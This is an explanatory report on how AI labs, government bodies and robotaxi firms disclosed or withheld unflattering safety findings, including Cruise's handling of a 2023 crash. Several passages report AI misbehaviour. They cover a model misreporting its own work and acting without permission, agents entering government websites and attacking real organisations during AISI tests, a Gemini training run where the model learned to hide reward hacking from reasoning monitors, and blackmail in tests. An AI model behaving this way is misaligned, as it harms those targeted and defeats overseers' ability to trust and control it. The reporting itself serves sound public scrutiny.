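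Outside organizations tested the cyber warning within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute had Mythos Preview attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. The institute cautioned that its network had no active defenders, so the result didn't show that the model could defeat a well-protected company. Mozilla said that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that the model had found.

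AISLE, a security company with a competing AI system, reported that small, cheap models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had advertised. But AISLE had shown those models the relevant pieces of code, and finding those pieces among millions of lines is much of the work. The experiment showed that Anthropic's model was less unusual at recognising flaws than it had seemed, but did not show that the warning was false.

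The best evidence came from people who weren't speaking to the public. An investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, republished by Techdirt, describes a recorded meeting at Microsoft, where staff were rushing to repair the flaws that Mythos was finding. An engineer asked whether the model had lived up to Anthropic's hype, and a manager answered "Yes". Microsoft was a partner in the programme, but a manager in an internal meeting had little reason to promote another company's product, especially one that was finding an embarrassing number of flaws in Microsoft's own code.

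By June Anthropic had counted more than 10,000 serious flaws and was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Anthropic also predicted that many other companies might have comparable models within six to twelve months and might release them without similar safeguards.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

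*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

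This supports the espionage report's general warning that AI would let attackers do more with fewer people. It also fits Forrester's view that attackers add AI to old methods. It can't confirm that the Chinese state was behind the 2025 campaign or that Claude did 80–90% of the work.

The attacks are harder to interpret for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had warned that the model could discover unknown flaws in large numbers, but most of the attacks apparently didn't need any. Perhaps Anthropic overestimated how useful such flaws would be to criminals. Or perhaps the restricted release worked, and the partners repaired the worst flaws before anyone else found them. The attacks could look the same in either case. The tests and repairs are better evidence. They show that the model could do roughly what Anthropic said, but not whether a public release would have caused a disaster.

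### What publication cost the companies

If alarm is a sales technique, it has sometimes backfired. Goldman describes a backlash after the Opus 4 card, in which some people said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. After Sacks attacked the company in October 2025, its co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a rebuttal, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

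The consequences grew in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable and Mythos 5. *The Trump administration's ban on Anthropic's AI models is a licensing regime* says that people who believed Anthropic was engaged in "fear-based marketing" were delighted and thought it had got what it deserved. LeCun agreed but opposed the ban, comparing it to a ban on the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to customers the government had cleared, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

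Anthropic's warnings may have helped to bring on the export controls. But the company had also been fighting the administration since February over its refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so the warnings may not have been the reason. Either way, the controls shut out some of Anthropic's own customers, which is evidence against a successful plot to win favourable rules, though it doesn't rule out that someone hoped for them.

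Defenders of publication are only partly right when they also say that rivals who published less escaped criticism. Goldman notes that OpenAI drew complaints in April 2025 for releasing GPT-4.1 with no system card, and that an expert called Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". Those complaints stayed mostly among specialists, while the blackmail story, which named Claude, reached the general public. In Anthropic's later study a Google model blackmailed just as often as Claude, but Google avoided the headlines because another company had run the test.

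Goldman worried that the backlash would teach other companies to keep quiet. In Bertomeu and colleagues' model, ridicule gives companies more to lose by disclosing, so fewer should publish. There is little evidence that this happened. The Opus 4 backlash can't have caused OpenAI's and Google's missing and late cards, which came before it, and Anthropic went on publishing bad results afterwards. Google's seven-week silence about its own break-ins in 2026 would fit the theory, but also several others.

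### OpenAI's halted model, September 2026

A company can also act on an alarming result instead of only announcing it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone but worse in two respects: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it kept working without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

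The marketing theory explains this poorly. Business customers have no use for an assistant that misreports its own work, and a cancelled launch brings in no revenue. However, OpenAI did say that the model was very capable and that its successors would be more so. It is also unclear how much OpenAI gave up. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay.

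The timing was useful to OpenAI. Its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day, and Altman was due to address the company's annual developer conference. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. The BBC, excerpted in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (2026), says that OpenAI issued an update on September 29 about incidents that had occurred in June and become public only the week before. OpenAI took about three months to report those incidents, but quickly announced a decision that reflected well on it.

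Three academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* approved of the halt. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions and said OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what its two criteria meant. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield was more suspicious, saying that the more companies talked about slowing down, the less changed. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's in London found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. OpenAI had given the direction of the change but no rates, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had applied a strict standard or caught a glaring fault.

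The two leading companies differed that summer in how much alarm they expressed. In August OpenAI paused some work because its upcoming model might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both were preparing to sell shares, so if fear reliably raised share prices, Anthropic would have had a financial reason to sound alarmed too.

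### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned stock listing on October 26, 2026. American securities law requires a prospectus to set out the material risks of the investment, and investors can sue over a false statement or a material omission. Anthropic described these risks in 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for the rocket and AI company SpaceX, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words, more than four times as many as in Meta's prospectus.

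The filing's most quoted passage warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the full sentence, printed in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), attributes the concern to people inside and outside the company and makes the danger conditional on inadequate safeguards. Amodei was much blunter when he publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

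Before the filing became public, The State of AI, a small news site, predicted that lawyers would translate talk of extinction into regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. The lawyers did some of this, but the filing still mentions extinction. An outsider can infer little from that about how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. A company risks a lawsuit if it omits a danger that later materialises, but faces hardly any penalty for listing one that doesn't, so its lawyers have good reason to list every danger. The filing also promotes the company. Ortutay notes that the founders' letter presents Anthropic as a company created largely to avoid AI's dangers.

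The less dramatic admissions are more informative, because they're specific and don't help the share price. Anthropic told investors that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, a September 2026 article in The Straits Times, describes an earlier draft, in which Anthropic said that the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

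The filing also discloses the four break-ins during Anthropic's security tests. In one, Mills reports, a model took administrator control, changed settings and read an individual's personal information. By then Anthropic had little choice about including the break-ins. In 2021 a US appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing security failures as a future possibility when it already knew of one. Anthropic would have risked a similar suit if it had told investors only that its models might someday break into other people's computers.

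## Findings withheld at Google DeepMind and the US standards institute

Anthropic had little choice under securities law about telling investors of its models' break-ins. No such law covers research papers, so a laboratory can finish a study and never release it. Outsiders usually won't learn that the study existed. When they do, they tend to hear about it from people who worked on it and later talked to a reporter.

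Two accounts of withheld findings appeared in 2025. One was about Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, and the other was about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards and evaluates AI models. In both cases, the sources said that somebody had decided not to release finished or nearly finished work.

### DeepMind's publication rules

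In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says the new policies required several approvals and put a six-month embargo on certain papers. The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

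Much of this withholding concerns trade secrets. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots, and OpenAI built its business on it. Google therefore had an obvious reason to delay papers on new methods, and such delays don't conceal failures.

Researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed weaker performance by Google's own models and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. One person told the Financial Times that DeepMind had blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because releasing it might have looked like retaliation.

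DeepMind answered that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company also disputed the story about the ChatGPT paper, saying that DeepMind didn't block papers about security flaws and routinely published them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaws.

Both accounts of the ChatGPT paper could be honest. A manager who asks for a delay and then for changes may not consider the paper blocked, even if the researcher who eventually gives up on it does. A log of when the authors submitted the paper and what the reviewers asked for would probably settle the matter, but DeepMind has not published one.

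The ChatGPT claim is also the harder one to explain by commercial self-interest. A company has an obvious reason to withhold a study that makes its own model look bad, but the same motive should make it eager to publish one that embarrasses a competitor. If DeepMind did hold the paper back, it may have feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing faults in DeepMind's models. Rivals are among the few outsiders with the skill and money to find deep faults in a leading model. If each keeps quiet about the others to protect itself, even without any agreement between them, the public loses some of its best-informed critics.

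The scientists who spoke to the newspaper had interests too. Researchers build careers on publications, and someone whose paper a manager has rejected may be quick to suspect a bad motive. But the current employees among them risked their jobs by talking, and several people described the same tightening of the rules, so their general account is fairly credible. Their claims about particular papers are weaker, because fewer people made them and someone on DeepMind's side contradicted one of the claims.

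Six months can be a long embargo for a result about an AI model, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. Kolb and Zhou's theory predicts that a firm finds old bad news easier to release. If DeepMind applied the embargo to a paper about a flaw, it would publish when admitting the flaw would do it little harm, and after the users who most needed the warning had stopped using the model.

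Google was also late with a safety document that spring, having released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the equivalent of a system card. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose such information, including the results of its risk assessments. A spokesperson replied that the model had been tested before release. Google later published a card, the one a specialist called "meager". The delay therefore looks more like slow or low-priority paperwork than an attempt to bury a result, though Google did choose to offer the model to customers before the card was ready.

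Keeping research private can make it harder for a lab to retain scientists. In August, Fortune (2026) reported figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks where AI specialists work. DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, down from roughly 12, and a quarter of those who had left in the past year went to Anthropic. Zeki's researchers suggested that the publication rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. DeepMind did not comment. Competitors were also offering very large salaries, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed. If scientists do leave over them, withholding research has a drawback that the simple models of disclosure omit.

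### A training mistake that Google reported

On October 13, 2026, Google published a long safety report on its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, and a shorter post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google disclosed that it had accidentally penalised a model in training for what the model wrote in its reasoning.

Models like Gemini write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers read these steps for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut its trainers didn't want. Penalizing visible signs of cheating can teach a model to cheat less, but it can also teach the model to stop mentioning that it cheats.

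In this run, the model left a growing share of its cheating unmentioned. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the safety report:

- Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent over the course of training.
- Features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common.
- At the start, the model left 11.2% of its reward hacks unmentioned. By the end, it left 36.4% unmentioned.

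Checking only the written reasoning for cheating would have missed about one case in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. In a comparable run that did not expose the model's reasoning, the model mentioned cheating at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

The disclosure was embarrassing because researchers at several companies, including Google, had publicly warned against this kind of training more than a year earlier. But it harmed Google less than it might have. Google described the run as small and "not part of any production model", so no customer had used the affected system. Google also used the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise models for what they write in their reasoning, which makes its current practice look careful. And the passage comes more than 90 pages into the report, where few journalists would have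 found it.

The topic was already awkward for Google. Cheng notes that a newer benchmark showed Gemini 3.1 Pro to be better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist. This is a concern because such a model could hide things from a monitor. Google may have expected questions on the subject, but probably not about a small internal run that outsiders had never heard of.

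The disclosure is good evidence against the broadest version of the charge, that Google blocks every unflattering result. It is weaker evidence against what the Financial Times reported, because the newspaper's sources complained mainly about comparisons with rivals, and this result includes no such comparison. Google had also been less forthcoming a month earlier, when it confirmed Gemini's break-ins at three companies after the press had the story.

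### The NIST report that never appeared

NIST has no product to protect, so commercial motives can't explain why findings were withheld there. In autumn 2024 it helped organise a red-teaming exercise, in which participants try to make AI systems misbehave so that others can learn from the failures. Wired, a technology magazine, reported in August 2025 that in two days the participants had found 139 new ways to make systems misbehave, including by producing misinformation or leaking personal data. They also found shortcomings in NIST's own framework for managing AI risks.

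One participant wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the group's report on these vulnerabilities "was never published". The participant noted that the date was January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions.

Several people familiar with the matter told Wired that NIST had withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration, according to The Decoder. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment.

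If these people are right, officials withheld the findings because they guessed that their superiors in the new administration would dislike them. Such suppression is hard to prove because there is no order for a court or a journalist to find.

The guess was partly correct. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from its framework, so a report that counted misinformation among AI failures could well have caused trouble. But The Decoder notes that the same plan called for the kind of exercise the unpublished report described. Officials might have been able to release the report with some changes of wording, but they apparently didn't, even after the plan came out.

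Politics may also have been only part of the reason. A former NIST staff member told Wired that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too, and compared the situation with past suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. An agency that already struggled to publish this work could have left the report unpublished during any change of government.

NIST could also have had a security reason for delay, since the report described working exploits. That would have justified waiting for repairs or removing details, but hardly withholding the whole report for good. The number 139, like other results of designed tests, doesn't show how often the systems would fail in ordinary use.

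The people who spoke to Wired had a stake in the story, because many of them presumably wanted the report released and the participants had lost public credit for their work. Their claim that the report existed and remained unpublished is well supported, since a participant has confirmed it under the name of a university. The claim about the motive is less certain, because outsiders have only the timing and the word of unnamed colleagues unless the officials who made the decision explain it or their emails become public.

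### What NIST published about DeepSeek

On September 30, 2025, about a month after Wired's article, NIST released a study of AI failures that suited the administration much better. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built privately with universities and federal agencies.

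CAISI's main findings were these:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- AI agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions that someone had planted to divert them from a user's task. CAISI tested this in a simulated environment.
- When testers used a common technique for getting round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
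- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the study an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Some critics dismissed the study as hostility to China. Defenders replied that they found none in the technical report's language, and that the critics were reading Lutnick's politics into the work of NIST's scientists.

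The measurements and the framing need to be judged separately. The gap between 94% and 8% is too large for wording to explain. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so outsiders can test the models, although they can't repeat CAISI's private tests. If CAISI had badly misstated the results, somebody could have shown it.

NIST's framing is easier to criticise. It announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but based this on only one American model, which cost 35% less on average for similar performance. It also tested for Chinese Communist Party narratives, where a Chinese model would probably do worse, and its announcement mentions no equivalent test for misleading claims that favour the American government.

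The choice of which models to examine was also political. The AI Action Plan directs NIST's CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, while nothing guaranteed publication of the failures found in the 2024 exercise. Counting NIST's published findings by country would therefore give a poor idea of where the failures are.

A later NIST evaluation, of DeepSeek V4, is some evidence that politics has not dictated the scores. Selected results were as follows:

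| Benchmark | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software, built by CAISI) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (natural sciences) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

The Chinese model beat Anthropic's on the last two benchmarks, a result that an agency bent on proving American dominance would have been tempted to omit. DeepSeek's largest deficit in the table is on PortBench, which CAISI built. This could be because the model's training data included material from the public tests, which a private test prevents, or because PortBench happens to suit American models. Outsiders can't settle the question without access to the test.

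NIST later published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which describes a contest that CAISI ran with the AI security company Gray Swan and other partners. A general ban on publishing red-teaming work therefore can't explain why the 2024 report was withheld.

### The testing framework the White House kept back

In 2026 the White House drew up a voluntary framework under which the government reviews advanced AI models before release. It finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

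Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that has often opposed the Trump administration, requested the text and related records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) set out the group's case that the government was deciding which companies could release products, and which customers could use them, under rules that neither Congress nor the public had seen.

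The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, officials said they had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the records: the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31; a draft executive order; and 28 messages to AI companies about "trusted partners", the customers cleared to use a model before its release.

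Officials gave several legal grounds, including commercial confidentiality, the privacy of internal deliberations and the risk that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The commercial ground makes sense for the 28 messages, which drew on companies' confidential customer lists. It is harder to see why the public can't read any part of a seven-page set of rules that the participating companies presumably know. Perhaps the document names weaknesses that the government looks for, which would help an attacker. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds.

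The refusal to release the framework limits what outsiders can infer from later silence. As in Dye's model, someone who doesn't know which models the government has tested, or for what, can't tell whether an absence of bad news means the tests went well. The framework is not a failure result, though, and the refusal doesn't suggest that any model failed a test.

### A government laboratory that reported its own failure

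The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, published its own bad news within a week. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems and found that AI agents under test had been acting against real people and organisations. It released its *Incident Report* on August 4.

The agents' attempts began on July 25, according to the technical report as quoted by Willison (2026), so the institute took about three days to notice them. It contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. AISI said that the attempts had failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

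AISI was frank about its own part. Out-Law, a legal news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes a 35-page technical report that lists five possible contributing factors. They include AISI's own decisions to switch off some of the models' safeguards and to give the agents internet access without telling them explicitly what they must not do there. AISI had little to gain from admitting this, because it asks companies to trust it with their most dangerous models.

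AISI, however, had less freedom to stay silent than NIST. Its agents had approached real people, including the software maintainer who refused their malicious code, and any of them could have gone to the press. OpenAI also published its own account the same day. NIST's exercise harmed nobody outside it, so there were no victims who could expose the unpublished report. The contrast between the two agencies therefore partly reflects their different circumstances, and one case from each is too little to show that British officials are more candid.

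Out-Law mentions commentators who wondered whether that summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. AISI is unlikely to have had that motive, because it has no model to sell. It does have an interest in showing that AI is risky enough to need a public testing body, but an institute trying to cause alarm would probably not have stressed that the attacks failed and that its own settings may have contributed to them.

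AISI kept reporting after the news coverage had faded. It had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, and on October 1 it said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. It had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designs them.

On October 23 the institute addressed why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted the most serious attack, and concluded that failures of alignment had contributed (AISI, 2026). This was a more comfortable subject for the institute because it shifts some attention from AISI's settings to Anthropic's model. Anthropic had the opposite interest, yet in September it had also judged its models' behaviour in its own break-ins to be misaligned. Because the two organisations had opposing interests, their similar conclusions are more credible together than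 either would be alone.

### Hoarding, or too little time to write

Some AI safety researchers think companies keep useful safety findings private for commercial reasons. Business customers want reliable models, so a technique that makes a model behave better is worth money, and a company may treat it as a trade secret. Publishing a paper about an unsolved flaw is risky for a different reason, because reporters and regulators may read it. The people who approve papers, such as lawyers and press staff, would be blamed for a scandal but get little credit for a useful publication.

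If this is right, withholding findings leaves the public uninformed and also leads other laboratories to waste time repeating the same work, or to build powerful models without a protection that somebody has already invented.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. Another former employee, who worked on policy, said OpenAI made it much harder to publish work that identified a problem without offering a solution. Researchers at Anthropic described fewer restrictions on publishing, but also said that not everything was published.

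The commercial motive for withholding research has limits. A customer may pay more for an agent that doesn't delete files, but probably not for one that slightly lowers the risk of a worldwide catastrophe, because everyone gets that benefit, including people who buy from a competitor. A company therefore gives up little revenue by sharing research on catastrophic risks, and can earn a good reputation. A secret also loses value as other laboratories make the same discovery. Some research is hard to classify, because methods for supervising advanced models can also make them more capable.

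Most unpublished safety work probably stays unpublished because writing takes time, not because anyone wanted to hide it. A test that convinces a company's engineers may need months of further experiments before it would convince a reviewer, and the people who ran it usually have another model to test. Many results are small or merely confirm what specialists expected. Anthropic's researchers described weighing a paper's usefulness against the effort of preparing it.

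The effort of writing up findings can't explain every case where they were withheld. NIST's participants had written their report, and a paper that DeepMind blocked in review must at least have existed as a draft. In such cases most of the writing was done, and the work stayed unpublished because somebody decided not to release it or failed to decide.

For the rest, publication records can help distinguish a lack of time from hoarding. If time is the main obstacle, flattering and embarrassing studies should take about equally long to appear after submission for approval. If companies hoard findings, the embarrassing studies should take longer or disappear more often. If a company released 80% of its flattering safety papers within a year of submission but 40% of the others, lack of time alone would be a poor explanation, unless the embarrassing papers also needed more work or more time for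 repairs.

Only the companies have the records for such a comparison. Each year, they could publish how many safety papers their staff submitted and how many were approved, delayed or refused, without revealing what any paper contained. The counts would still miss studies that researchers never wrote up because they expected a refusal.

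## Crash evidence withheld from regulators and courts by Cruise and Tesla

Outsiders have to guess at DeepMind's and NIST's motives because neither has released records of its decisions. They know far more about Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). After one of Cruise's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023, lawyers read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. Tesla's internal records are less public, but a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash uncovered data that the company had said it didn't have.

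### The federal crash-reporting order

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, like those in robotaxis, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers "Level 2" systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed but require a human driver to keep paying attention. The order applies if the system was engaged at any point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

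When Cruise had its crash, companies had one day to report a serious one and had to send an update on the tenth day. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, relaxed this:

- Companies now have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. The automatic ten-day update is gone.
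- The need to tow a vehicle away no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable by itself.
- Companies report lesser crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly, generally only if they expect the property damage to exceed $1,000.

*NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, mentions earlier speculation that the new administration would repeal the order. NHTSA says the changes reduce burdens and help it collect useful information more efficiently.

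NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but a company can ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative, which is the written account of the crash. The narrative is usually the only part of a report that explains the crash, and Cruise left the dragging out of its narrative. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

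### What Cruise knew by the next morning

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Nissan driver fled. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect her underneath, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

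The fullest account of what followed is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator in January 2024. The firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it did not interview any of the regulators who said Cruise had misled them.

The first news stories blamed the Cruise car and didn't mention the Nissan. Executives had a short video that showed the Nissan's role, and one wrote that the company was "under siege". At about 1 a.m. the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, made a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any executive knew of the dragging at that hour, though the clip looks like an attempt to hide it.

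A contractor and two remote operators may have known. The contractor had photographed a trail of blood at the scene. One operator had seen the car "already pulling over to the side", according to notes of an internal interview, and the other had seen and heard "the bumps". Quinn Emanuel learned of both operators only after Cruise laid off about a quarter of its workforce in December. One then declined an interview and the other never replied. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote staff had seen.

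By morning there was much less doubt:

- At 3:45 a.m. an engineer, Matt Wood, told 77 colleagues in an internal channel that the car had moved after the collision, apparently with the woman underneath.
- At 6:00 a.m. a crisis meeting of more than 100 people discussed the movement.
- At 6:28 a.m. staff received a link to a 45-second video that showed the dragging.
- At 6:45 a.m. senior leaders discussed whether to correct the company's public statement, and decided not to.

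One participant recalled the argument that Cruise would lose credibility if it changed a statement it had already made. An employee wrote that the leaders were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

Cruise's press staff kept showing reporters a video that left out the dragging. Well into the afternoon, they also told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They had drafted that line before they knew it was wrong, but senior members of the team knew by then. Cruise dropped the line only on October 13, when a lawyer objected. Forbes had already reported the dragging, citing a San Francisco politician, after Cruise chose not to answer its questions.

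### What Cruise told each audience

| Audience | What Cruise told or showed it on October 3 | How it learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Press | A cut video and the false claim of an immediate stop | Forbes, October 6 |
| NHTSA | A video that cut out before the dragging, then the full file that afternoon, and a written report that omitted it | From the full file |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed: the full video, according to most of the Cruise staff present | From another agency |
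| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, played clearly several times | From the video, that afternoon |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | A phone call that did not mention it | From the full video at the latest, October 19 |

Cruise's staff would play the recording and answer any questions about it, an approach they called letting the "video speak for itself". When city officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, Cruise said yes. But in the meeting with NHTSA, Wood's home internet connection kept failing, and at one point he paused the video and didn't restart it. Nobody told the regulators what they had missed.

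Cruise had prepared for that question. According to notes from a meeting beforehand, the deputy general counsel called the second movement the "Biggest issue candidly". Afterwards another lawyer wrote that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it received the whole file.

A paralegal who said he knew nothing about the dragging drafted the written report. Two lawyers and a press officer received his draft, and somebody changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her. Nobody raised the dragging, though the form calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise reported no updates in the ten-day report. It described the dragging to NHTSA in writing on November 3, after pressure from GM.

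The DMV officials say they never saw the end of the video. One Cruise employee who attended the meeting agreed, several others disagreed, and an examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Everyone accepts that Cruise did not say aloud that its car had dragged someone.

Accounts of the CPUC call conflict. In a sworn declaration filed by the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), its analyst said that Cruise's representative told her the car had stopped immediately, and that he did not offer her a video. He says he did offer one. His colleague wrote on October 10, before the commission accused Cruise of anything, that the company had made the offer. This gives his account some support, though the colleague was not on the call.

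### Intent to deceive, or poor judgement

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that anyone at Cruise set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of the company's obligations to them. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the whole video within three hours of their meeting and played it for city officials the same day. A company planning to hide the dragging from the DMV would be unlikely to show the video to other agencies that might tell the DMV about it, as one of them did.

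This is persuasive against a coordinated plan, but less so about what individuals did once the video had failed. Quinn Emanuel heard second-hand accounts of an employee saying "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting. It reasonably held that such relief doesn't prove an intent to deceive beforehand. But anyone who was relieved knew that the DMV had missed something important and could have told it afterwards. An accidental omission can become suppression if people notice it and don't correct it.

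Cruise's senior leaders knew about the dragging, discussed telling the press and deliberately chose not to. The head of communications wanted to avoid another round of news stories and wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". The documents clearly show that the motive was to protect the company's reputation.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors set the charge aside and would pursue it only if the company broke the agreement's terms.

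Cruise avoided a trial by making the admission, so it was not simply a statement against interest. "Influence" is also a broader word than "deceive". The prosecutors' account is close to Quinn Emanuel's and includes the technical trouble with the video. The two differ mainly in how they describe the same conduct, and each description suits the side that gave it. Cruise's lawyers had a client facing several investigations, and prosecutors prefer a resolution in which the defendant accepts the charge.

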